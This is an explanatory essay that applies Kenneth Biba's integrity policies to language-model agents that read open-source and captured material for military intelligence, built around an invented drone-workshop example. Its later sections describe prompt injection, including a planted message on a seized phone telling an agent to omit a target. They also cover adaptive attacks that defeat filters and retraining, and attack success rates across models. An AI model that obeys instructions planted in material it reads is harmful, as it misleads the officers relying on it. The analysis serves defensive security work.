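# Biba's no-read-down rule and AI agents that must read open-source and captured material

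## Agents that read open-source and captured material

Kenneth Biba's no-read-down rule, a computer security principle from the 1970s, forbids a highly trusted program from reading data that deserves less trust than it does, because bad data could corrupt what the program does. Military and intelligence agencies now run language models on public web pages, the contents of seized phones and other material that an enemy may have written, and the models are useful largely because they read this material.

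An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can cause actions as well as text. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, such as one to look up a phone number in a database. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model can use to produce its next output. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and describes agents that combine several investigative tools in one workflow, including Shodan and Censys (search engines for internet-connected devices) and dark-web crawlers.

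An agent's context can simultaneously hold an officer's order, the agency's standing policy, a database record and a text message from a seized phone, and any of them can influence the next tool call.

### Secrecy and integrity

Secrecy concerns who may see a piece of data, and integrity concerns who may have altered it. Computer systems can record either one with a label, a machine-readable mark that carries a level. Often one level is high when the other is low. For example, an army may keep its possession of a certain phone highly secret, although the enemy wrote every message on it. The army's own published safety manual has low secrecy and high integrity, because anyone may read it and soldiers can rely on every line.

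A breach in November 2026 shows the difference between a loss of secrecy and a loss of integrity. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, discovered that hackers had got into an unclassified system for analysing open-source material. Starks (2026) reports in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* that a source familiar with the breach described a disruption and limited exposure. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that an adversary gains by seeing what analysts search for and which topics they track. Such exposure is a loss of secrecy. If the intruders had instead rewritten a few stored articles before analysts opened them, the system would have lost integrity even if nothing had leaked. Starks reports no such tampering. Bernstein also said that these networks are hard to secure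 because they have to stay open to the public internet to work.

### Who could have written the material

Open-source material is publicly available information such as web pages, social media and broadcasts. Anyone can write it, including people who know that intelligence analysts will read it. The New York Times counted more than 110 AI-generated fake images and videos during the first two weeks of the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026), from NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, describes AI-driven personas that join real conversations on social media and imitate the behaviour of the people in them.

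A respectable publisher is only a limited safeguard against false or unlabelled material. The Decoder also traces how photographs from the agency SalamPix reached German newsrooms through a French picture agency. Der Spiegel removed several images that were very likely AI-generated, and an Iranian photographer admitted feeding pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform into the supply chain without labelling them as such. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had disrupted Russian and Iranian operations that used fake journalists to place propaganda in news outlets. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale. An agent that trusts a page because of its publisher would have accepted both the photographs and the propaganda.

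Captured material means papers, phones, drives and other media that an army has taken from an adversary. Fewer people could have written to it than to open-source material, but the owner is not the only one. Everyone who sent a message or file to the owner of a captured phone has written to that phone, as has anyone who held it before him. The army's own technicians could also alter the phone by mishandling it.

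Analysts nevertheless prize captured material for its integrity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Document Exploitation as a New Intelligence Discipline* quotes Colonel Joseph Cox, who said the material's true significance was that adversaries "never expected their material to be captured". Someone who keeps a ledger for his own use has little reason to lie in it. That is a good argument for trusting a ledger, but it weakens once an adversary knows that his enemy routinely feeds the contents of seized phones to a language model, because he could then easily plant a file on a hundred phones and wait for one to be seized.

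Militaries already think of each other's AI as something to deceive. In *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones*, Peck (2026) reports a US request for proposals for software "personas" that would generate the phone signals of people who do not exist, to mislead enemy systems that look for patterns in phone traffic. The request concerns radio metadata, not planted handsets.

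An enemy may still be able to add to material after it has been captured. In *Силовики рассказали, как нейросети помогли выудить важную информацию у ВСУ*, Нармания (2026) relays a Russian battalion commander's account for the state news agency RIA Novosti. By this account, a surrendered Ukrainian platoon commander carried a phone that held maps and firing positions and was still logged in to group chats with his officers. The Russians read the chats for hours, learned which vehicles were leaving and where they were going, and persuaded the Ukrainians to drop supplies on positions that Russian troops had already passed. When the captive's commanders grew suspicious and asked for a photograph, the Russians used neural networks to make him look wounded. A state agency is an unreliable source in wartime, and the story may be embellished. But a phone that stays connected keeps receiving messages,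 and an enemy who suspects a capture can choose what to send. Disconnecting the phone from every network prevents this.

Adversary-controlled material consists of files and systems still in enemy hands, such as an enemy server that an intelligence service has broken into or a forum that the enemy runs. The owner can change a file between two readings, or recognise the visitor and serve it a version that no one else sees. The data on a disconnected phone in an evidence bag, by contrast, stays the same between readings.

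### From seizure to report

Armies call the work on captured items document and media exploitation, and it begins with seizure and an inventory. *65 Million Digital Files, Half-Million Documents* (Benson, 2023) reports, for example, that the Israeli military had collected 65 million digital files and half a million paper documents by late December 2023, two months into its ground operation in Gaza. According to The Washington Times (2023), the items included laptops, flash drives, notebooks, maps and body cameras, and a unit made up mostly of reservists was assigned to sort them.

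Nobody can read all of that, so triage comes next. *Document Exploitation (DOCEX)*, an encyclopedia article on the US Army's procedures, describes screening as a rapid but systematic evaluation to find documents with priority information, which analysts then exploit at once. According to the article, the inventory is meant to keep people accountable for each item and preserve its value as evidence. A Defense Intelligence Agency document describes a process in which paper is separated from digital and analog media on arrival, and triage and database entry come before translation.

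C-IED COE, a NATO-accredited centre on improvised explosives, offers the *VNCF NATO Document and Media Exploitation Course*. The course covers the data that investigators extract from phones (text messages, images, call records, satellite-navigation logs, Bluetooth pairings and connections to cell towers) and from drones (imagery and telemetry). Some of these records are harder to fake than others; a consistent history of tower connections takes more work to fake than a text message. The last stage of the process is a report for people who will probably never see the phone.

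Language models are especially well suited to triage, translation and reporting. Riverside Research's *Augmenting Foreign Materiel Exploitation* describes Forest, a prototype the company developed for a US Air Force squadron that studies foreign equipment. Forest automatically translates, summarises and tags documents from recovered devices. This description comes from the developer, and a prototype is still some way from routine use.

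### Documented use

The clearest public case involving open-source material is the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, which spent much of 2024 in the Pacific. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* relays two officers' account of using generative AI to search thousands of articles, reports, images and videos from the countries where the unit operated. DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific* reports that the unit also summarised situation reports with a generative model on both unclassified and classified systems. A separate tool from Vannevar Labs found mentions of the unit in foreign media, and officers presented the results to commanders about every two weeks.

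Staff across the 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a CIA-built system that summarises large amounts of open-source material, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (2026). This trade article presents both under the heading of agentic AI, although summarising alone doesn't make a system an agent. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports a stronger claim by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, that the agency recently produced its first fully autonomous intelligence report. He also said that it tested 300 AI projects over the past year.

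The best-described link between language tools and targeting is in Israel's military. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) cites an Israeli intelligence officer who said the military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and audio messages. Staff can then check the results against the military's own targeting systems. These intercepts raise much the same integrity problem as captured or public material, because their content comes from the people under surveillance.

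Accounts of recent operations are vaguer. Euronews' *Inside the US’s AI plans for defence and future warfare* (2026) says American media reported that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro and in preparations for one against Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. These reports don't establish what Claude read. The Media Line's *How Is AI Shaping the Battlefield and Narrative War* says Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command confirmed that AI tools help his forces process large volumes of data in the war with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions on what to shoot. The command did not name the systems. In September 2026, CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked actor had also used Claude, to try to target US naval forces.

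### Announced plans, and the tools within reach

The CIA intends to put AI assistants into all its analysis platforms over the next few years. The Decoder adds that the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which oversees its covert hacking, is also to make greater use of AI. Agents are most likely to come into contact with adversary-controlled systems through the Center's plan and through AI work at a Cyber Command centre, for which US lawmakers set aside $250 million, according to Euronews. Eric Miller, an open-source adviser at the Defense Intelligence Agency, wants automation to sift tens of millions of pieces of data and to get the resulting reports out faster. *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, 2026) presents automating the reporting as something the agency still needs to do. In Israel, the signals-intelligence Unit 8200 was still building its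 own language model from millions of intercepted Palestinian conversations when +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* revealed the project.

Public accounts describe what these systems read in much more detail than what they can do. Most of the documented systems search, translate and summarise, and then a person decides. However, they are getting closer to more consequential tools. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) announced that all Marines would get access to Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform where people use AI features alongside command functions. The announcement does not establish whether a model can issue a command on the platform without a person.

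Text alone can also lead forces to act. Boniello (2026), in *Shock Report Reveals US Military Almost Engaged Chinese Ship*, relays a report that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because of an "entirely false" intelligence report from an AI chatbot. If that account is right, a chatbot can bring forces close to acting on false intelligence without having access to a weapon or a drone.

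Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested open-source intelligence agents only in conditions where no adversary was trying to mislead them. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took its tasks from the daily work of threat analysts at a large technology company, who sort articles, follow links to further evidence and draft a report. The four models tested often struggled to tell correct information from incorrect. Newer models have long since overtaken two of them, GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

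### An invented example: the drone workshop

This case and its numbers are invented. A patrol captures a phone from a man who delivers parts for attack drones. An officer orders an agent to search the phone and the public channels that mention its number or owner, and to find the workshop where the drones are built. The army gives every piece of information an integrity level, which ranks how confident the army is that no one has tampered with it.

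| Level | Information |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | Orders and policy |
| 2 | The army's own vetted databases |
| 1 | Partner and commercial reports |
| 0 | Open-source, captured and adversary-controlled material |

Each tool requires a minimum level, which rises with the harm that a wrong call could do.

| Tool | Level required |
| --- | --- |
| Search, translation, case notes | 0 |
| Writing to the shared intelligence database | 2 |
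| Tasking a reconnaissance drone | 2 |
| Nominating a target | 3 |

The agent starts with the officer's order, at level 3. A vetted database, at level 2, lists the phone's owner as a courier. The agent finds a message on the phone that gives a grid square and mentions a garage, and a photograph in a public channel that may show the same garage. Both are at level 0. A commercial satellite company's report of unusual night traffic in the street is at level 1. The agent can translate the message, search for more photographs and write up its case notes without difficulty. To send a drone over the garage, it has to give the tasking tool a location, and the only grid square it has came from the phone.

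## Biba's integrity rules and where they collide with such agents

Whether the agent may give that grid square to the drone depends on which of Biba's policies the army enforces. Kenneth Biba developed them under a US Air Force contract and published them in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). The Air Force wanted a computer that people with different clearances could safely share, and it already had rules to stop secrets from leaking. Biba added rules against sabotage, because maliciously changing crucial information can do more damage than leaking it.

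### What Biba meant by integrity

A program has integrity, in Biba's sense, if people can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour. It can have integrity even if that code of behaviour is a bad one or the information it handles is false. If an authorised clerk mistypes the courier's address in the army's vetted database, the wrong address is stored at level 2 like every other entry. Biba concedes that his rules do little against such accidents.

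Biba assumes that someone outside the system has already checked that a program works properly. The remaining task is to stop anyone from corrupting it, which he calls sabotage. In direct sabotage, the attacker changes the program or its data, as when an enemy breaks into the army's database and changes the courier's street. In indirect sabotage, the program takes in something the attacker prepared, as when an enemy leaves a false message on a phone for the army's agent to find. To prevent indirect sabotage, a system has to track where information came from and what path it took.

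The assumption that a program works properly is hard to satisfy with a language model. A model can make up a grid square that appears nowhere in its context, even without enemy interference. Biba classes such faults as internal threats and leaves them to program verification, but nobody can yet verify a large language model in the way he intended. The army in the workshop example started its agent at level 3 without such verification.

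### The axioms

Biba divides a computer system into active subjects (running programs) and passive objects (files and other stores of data). Each subject or object x has an integrity level, written il(x). Levels can also include compartments such as logistics or budget control, so some pairs of levels can't be ranked, but the workshop example needs only the numbers 0 to 3.

A subject s can read an object o, write to it, or invoke another subject, which means asking that program to do something. An agent's tool call is an invocation. The three policies treat these actions as follows.

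| Policy | Reading | Writing | Invoking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | s reads o ⇒ il(s) ≤ il(o) | s writes o ⇒ il(o) ≤ il(s) | s₁ invokes s₂ ⇒ il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) |
| Low-water mark | s may read any o; il(s) then becomes min(il(s), il(o)) | As above, with the current il(s) | As above, with the current il(s₁) |
| Ring | s may read any o; il(s) stays the same | As above | As above |

All three policies prevent direct sabotage by forbidding a program to change anything more trusted than itself or to invoke a more trusted program. They differ only in what happens when a program reads something less trusted than itself, which is how indirect sabotage occurs. The strict policy forbids the reading, the low-water-mark policy allows it but lowers the program's trust level, and the ring policy allows it and leaves that level unchanged.

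Assigning levels to captured material takes more care than it did in Biba's setting. Biba set an object's level by the damage that sabotaging it could do to national security. This works well inside a closed system, where only trusted programs can write to the important files, so those files are also trustworthy. But an enemy wrote the contents of a captured phone before it entered the system. By Biba's criterion the phone still deserves a high level, because tampering with it after its seizure could ruin an operation. A rule about reading needs levels based on who could have written to an object, which is how the workshop table ranks the phone.

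Mayfield, Roskos and colleagues objected in *Integrity in Automated Information Systems* (1991), a report for the US National Computer Security Center, that there were no established criteria for assigning integrity levels, although governments had long had them for classifying secrets. They also doubted that ranking the "quality" of data and users suited most practical problems. Ranking suits the workshop's problem better than most, since an army's orders and an enemy's text messages are easy to rank. Partner reports are harder, and the army used its judgment to put them at level 1.

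### The strict policy

Biba proved that under the strict policy no chain of reads and writes can carry information to a higher integrity level than it started from. Suppose that program s₁ reads object o₁ and writes o₂, program s₂ reads o₂ and writes o₃, and so on until sₙ writes oₙ₊₁. Take any program sᵢ in the chain:

1. It read oᵢ, so il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ).
2. It wrote oᵢ₊₁, so il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ).
3. Together these give il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ).

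Integrity levels never rise along the chain, so the last object's level is no higher than the first's: il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁).

The proof holds whatever the programs do, even if one is malicious, badly written or a language model that nobody understands, as long as the system checks every access and the integrity levels are right. This makes it attractive for securing an agent, because nobody has to predict how the model will react to what it reads.

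The officer wants a location to travel from the phone, at level 0, into a drone order, at level 2, which the theorem rules out. The agent needs il(agent) ≤ 0 to read the phone and il(agent) ≥ 2 to task the drone. No level satisfies both, and adding more agents, summaries or intermediate files to the chain can't help. The army must give up either having the agent read the phone or having it task the drone.

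| Agent's fixed level | What it can read | What it can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Orders and policy | Every tool |
| 2 | Orders, policy and vetted databases | Every tool except target nomination |
| 1 | All of these, plus partner and commercial reports | Search, translation and case notes |
| 0 | Everything | Search, translation and case notes |

The army started the agent at level 3, so it cannot open the phone. It also cannot open the army's own database to learn that the phone's owner is a courier, because the database is at level 2.

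Under Biba's invocation rule, a call and its reply count as two invocations, one in each direction, and both are allowed only if the two programs have the same level. A level-3 agent may therefore start a level-0 search of public channels, but the search tool may not reply. The agent may not read the results from a file either, because the file would also be at level 0.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, describe the same conflict for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A planning model that never sees untrusted content can still do tasks that don't depend on such content, but data-dependent tasks become "impossible by construction". They add that treating the whole screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless. Finding the workshop is a data-dependent task because the officer doesn't know its location.

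Human analysts could get around the rule because Biba let one person work at several levels. An analyst could read the phone in a level-0 session, log out, log in again at level 3 and type the grid square into the drone order. He carried the location from level 0 to level 3 in his head, where the computer couldn't enforce the rule. An agent reads the message and writes the order within a single context, so this transfer now happens inside the computer.

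### The low-water-mark policy

Under the low-water-mark policy the agent can open everything, and each reading can cost it tools.

| What the agent reads | Level of the material | Agent's level afterwards | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The officer's order | 3 | 3 | Nothing |
| The courier's entry in the vetted database | 2 | 2 | Target nomination |
| The satellite company's report | 1 | 1 | The drone, and writing to the shared database |
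| The message on the phone | 0 | 0 | Nothing more |

The agent now has the grid square, but it can only search, translate and write case notes. It could have tasked the drone before reading the satellite report, but at that point it had no location to send it to. Reading the phone first would have lowered the agent's integrity level from 3 to 0 in one step and left it with the same restrictions.

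Biba's proof carries over with a small change. Once a program has read oᵢ, its level is at most il(oᵢ), and the writing rule then keeps oᵢ₊₁ at or below that level. This policy gives protection similar to the strict policy's, but Biba complained of its "rather disagreeable behavior". The set of things that a program may change can shrink every time it reads, which makes the program awkward to write. A read can also put files the program needs out of reach and keep it from finishing its work, and the only remedy is to restart it. Restarting the workshop agent returns it to level 3 with an empty context and no grid square. If it then opens the case notes it made from the phone, it drops to 0 again.

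Designers of modern agents have nevertheless adopted this policy. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a system for managing agents' memory, anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest authority among them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) starts from the principle that a model which reads untrusted data should drop to the privilege of the data's source. Unlike the strict policy, this one doesn't require anyone to pick the agent's level in advance, so an agent that turns out not to need the phone keeps its better tools.

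Taken literally, the policy would put the agent at level 0 before it opened any files, because developers train language models largely on public text from the web, and the training process reads that text and writes the model. An army that starts its agent at level 3 has therefore already made one large exception to the rule.

Biba also considered a version in which the integrity levels of objects fall as well as those of subjects, which makes improper changes visible but doesn't prevent them. The workshop agent could then write to the shared intelligence database after reading the phone, but any object it wrote to would fall to level 0, as would every program that later read that object. Biba expected careless use to leave every subject and object at the lowest level of anything accessed.

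### The ring policy and the audit-only variant

Under the ring policy, the agent stays at level 3 as it reads the order, the database, the satellite report and the phone. It sends the drone to the grid square in the message, and it could also nominate the garage as a target. In each case the system compares the agent's level with the tool's, finds 3 ≥ 2 or 3 ≥ 3, and allows the call. The comparison doesn't consider where the grid square came from, so a location planted by an enemy passes as easily as a real one.

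Biba acknowledged this gap. Since nothing outside the program prevents a corrupting read, the program has to validate whatever it reads, and someone has to verify that it does. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the ring policy relies on subjects to process their inputs correctly, while the strict policy is based on the assumption that a subject may be contaminated by its sources. A short program that copies phone numbers into a table and rejects everything else can be trusted because an engineer can check what it does with any input, but a language model that interprets a courier's messages cannot be checked in the same way.

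Another variant records possible corruption but does not block any access. Every subject and object has a current corruption level, cl. When a subject reads an object, cl(s) becomes min(cl(s), cl(o)), and when it writes to one, cl(o) becomes min(cl(s), cl(o)). The workshop agent's level falls to 0 when it reads the phone, and the drone order it then writes also gets a level of 0. The drone still flies, but an officer who checks the record afterwards can see that enemy-written material may have influenced the order.

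Biba thought such a record useful where systems share information in a generally benign environment, but he warned that it does not prevent compromise. Messages on a captured phone don't come from a benign environment. An officer could still get some protection by checking the record before he approves a drone flight, but then it would be his refusal, not the record, that stops the drone, and Biba's variant doesn't require his approval.

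### Why Biba recommended the strict policy

In the MITRE report, Biba recommends the strict policy because it gives the greatest practicable protection, especially against Trojan horses, which are programs that do hidden harm while appearing useful. He also favors it because it is simple and applies everywhere, which makes it easier to certify that a system enforces it. The low-water-mark policy offers similar protection, but he judges its shifting levels undesirable in practice. Young observes in *Modeling Integrity* that only the strict policy had much continuing influence, and it is what people usually mean by "the Biba model".

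Biba expected the strict policy he recommended to be most useful on systems with many components that need different levels of protection and share a lot of data across those levels. He considered the ring policy a viable alternative for users who would find the strict policy too cumbersome. The ring policy gives programmers much more freedom and still blocks direct sabotage. However, protection against indirect sabotage then depends on programming conventions and on users' own checks, and he saw no way to guarantee either.

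Biba's case for the ring policy fits an intelligence agent in one respect, because the agent is useless if it can't read. But the people who wrote the material on a captured phone have no access to the army's databases or drone controls. They can influence those systems only through what the agent reads, which the ring policy doesn't restrict. Biba's trade-off made sense for a shared computer whose files came mostly from its own users, but it is much worse for an agent that constantly reads enemy phones.

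### Why a SECRET stamp adds no integrity

Biba modelled the strict policy on a theory of secrecy that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had developed a few years earlier. Their first report, *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), set out a general mathematical model of a secure computer. Biba restates the resulting policy in two axioms, where sl(x) is the secrecy level of x. These axioms are his own reading and writing rules with the inequalities reversed.

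| Action | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba's strict policy (integrity) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s reads o | sl(o) ≤ sl(s) | il(s) ≤ il(o) |
| s writes o | sl(s) ≤ sl(o) | il(o) ≤ il(s) |

An agent with a Secret clearance and integrity level 3 may read a public web page under Bell-LaPadula, because its clearance covers public material. Biba's strict policy forbids the same read because anyone could have written the page, so a system that enforces both policies has to refuse it.

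Suppose the army copies the courier's messages into a file and stamps it SECRET. The file stays at integrity level 0 because the stamp records the damage that disclosure would do, not who wrote the messages. A stamp that the enemy put on his own document before its capture doesn't raise the document's integrity level either. He may have wanted to protect the document, or he may have wanted a reader to think he did.

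Biba offered a last resort for systems on which even the ring policy was too restrictive. Secrecy levels could serve as integrity levels if a program could write only to objects at exactly its own secrecy level. A program without a clearance could then not alter a SECRET database. This can go badly wrong in the workshop, where an agent running at SECRET may read the SECRET file of messages and write to any SECRET database. An enemy's claim can therefore enter the army's best records without the agent breaking a rule. The army's published safety manual counts as unclassified, so any unclassified program may rewrite it.

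Biba recognized half of this problem, giving the example of a database of interstate transport routes that many programs need to read but almost none should be able to change. No single level can express both requirements, and he acknowledged that the last resort doesn't solve this. Applying both full sets of rules to one shared label also fails. To read an object, a program's level must then be both at least and at most the object's level, so the program can read only at its own level. Ray (2018) explains in a computer security course that the constraints conflict and no information flows between classes. The remedy is to keep two independent labels.

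Biba argued that a person's clearance could set the range of integrity levels open to them, because someone trusted not to divulge information is unlikely to alter it maliciously. This is reasonable for staff, because clearance investigations examine their loyalty, but it doesn't transfer to an agent. A text message from a courier's phone can mislead a language model that an army runs on a top-secret network, even if nothing ever leaks from that network.

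### When reading can amount to executing

Biba counts execution as a form of reading, because a subject that executes an object gets its instructions by reading that object. He therefore has no separate rule for running a program, and the strict policy's ban on reading less trusted data also stops a trusted program from running less trusted code.

On an ordinary computer, reading data and running code are still different operations. Software that extracts messages from a phone loads them as data and, unless it has a flaw, cannot run anything in them as instructions. This allows a compromise between the strict and ring policies, in which a trusted program may read less trusted data but may not run less trusted code. Much everyday software works roughly this way.

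A language model makes that compromise hard to enforce. It receives both the officer's order and the courier's message as text, and it may act on a sentence in either. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare this with database queries, where a formal grammar lets software set the command before it adds any user's data. Natural language has no such grammar, and they conclude that the separation of commands from data has to be enforced outside the model. A model may well ignore most commands in captured messages, but that does not give the same assurance as Biba's theorem, which covers every possible input. Under the rule, an agent that reads a message therefore has to count as one that might follow commands in it.

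Even a model that never mistook a message for a command would not restore the compromise. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a separate problem, judgment manipulation, in which the danger lies in the data that an agent must read to make its decision. This case falls within Biba's definition of reading, under which a subject reads information when it can make a choice based on that information and end up in a different state as a result. A message that gives a false grid square for the garage contains no command, but an agent that relies on it will still send the drone to the wrong street.

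## Instructions planted in the material

An enemy who expects a language model to process seized phones might also plant a message on the courier's phone telling any such model to leave the garage out of its notes. If the workshop agent complies, the officer gets case notes that omit the garage. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads and the model follows it as an instruction.

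The workshop's integrity levels would not prevent this attack, because writing case notes requires only level 0. They matter when the planted instruction is for an action that requires a higher level, such as a drone flight. How much the army needs the levels depends partly on how often planted text works, and developers now report that it rarely works on their best models.

### Why the model has no firm boundary

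When a tool extracts the phone's messages, ordinary software usually puts markers around them in the context to show where the result begins and ends. But the model computes its output from the whole context, markers included, and nothing guarantees that it will treat only the officer's words as instructions. Developers train models to favour the user's instructions and to treat tool results as material to work on, but an input unlike those in training can defeat this learned tendency. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and others, who found that neither prompting nor further training reliably gave models a usable separation between instructions and data.

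Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's message, because an agent needs to follow some of them. A database may return an error with an instruction to send the date in another format, and a useful agent will do so. An officer may tell the agent to follow the handling procedure in the army's manual. The model has to judge from wording and circumstances which instructions to follow, and an attacker can imitate both.

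### The cure for SQL injection

When the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, he compared it to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the SQL language to query many databases. Suppose an old army program looks up phone owners by pasting a name into a line of SQL. An attacker who controls the name can insert characters that end the name early, then add his own command. The database receives one line of text and runs the attacker's command along with the army's query.

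Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program sends the query with an empty slot where the name will go. The database works out the query's structure before it accepts the name, so it treats whatever the attacker has written as a name and never runs it. Narisetty and colleagues stress that fixing the structure solved the problem, not better recognition of malicious queries. They also mention old telephone networks, where control tones travelled on the same channel as the caller's voice, so callers could forge them. The industry later moved the control signals to a separate channel.

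An agent's designer can put the courier's messages in a marked slot too, but the effect isn't the same. A database can look up a name without understanding it, whereas the agent has to understand the messages because the officer wants its next search to depend on what they mean. Whoever writes a message can therefore use it to try to dictate that search.

### Filters and retraining

Two published defences try to make the slot work anyway. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and sandwiching repeats the user's instruction after the untrusted text. In 2025 Nasr and others tested these and ten other defences. Most of the twelve had let almost no attacks through in their designers' own tests, which used a fixed list of attacks. Nasr's team let the attackers study each defence and adapt to it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the adapted attacks succeeded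 more than 95% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching and more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and human attackers reached 100%.

Two of the twelve, PromptGuard and Model Armor, are filters that look for planted instructions in text. Attackers beat both more than 90% of the time. Another detector, Attention Tracker, separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. On a different set it missed 69% of attacks, and after a trivial change to the attacks it missed them all.

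A filter can also discard material the army wanted. PromptGuard throws out any document it flags, along with the data in it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test on a small model, Qwen3-4B, in which an agent behind PromptGuard finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time under one attack. An enemy who knew about such a filter could hide a genuine document from the agent by adding text that triggers the filter. The army could avoid this by sending flagged files to a human analyst, if there weren't too many.

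The other common defence is to retrain the model on attacks that worked. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The team retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, against 11 for the other copy. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups tested. The team had picked tasks that simple attacks had already broken, so the hijacking rates don't represent everyday use.

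The researchers attribute this to the tools mostly rewording a few tricks. Their training system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a public test of everyday tasks. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. A vendor's count of the attacks its agent has survived is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would fare against an enemy who has devised his own trick.

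### Success rates against current models

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, was among the models of its time most resistant to planted instructions. An attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Rival models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. Narisetty and colleagues say the test involved agentic coding, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the results to a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The coding label may be a mistake, because the contents list of Anthropic's system card, the safety report that came with the model, puts Gray Swan's benchmark under tool use and lists coding separately.

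Attack success rates have since fallen a long way. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's own results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. It adds that Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

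The system cards of September 2026 continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Gray Swan has since launched its own public tracker, which matters because most such figures come from the developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally easier to manipulate. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

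| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Test | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's results | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic's results | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic's results | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI's results | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI's results | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker | iAfrica |
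| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one company's results and 27.0% in the other's, so the tests differ. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. But the gap between the best closed models and the worst open ones is far too large for differences between tests to explain. An army that wants to run a model on its own isolated computers may well consider an open one. It would then have to measure that model's resistance to planted instructions itself, because the good results in the table are for other models.

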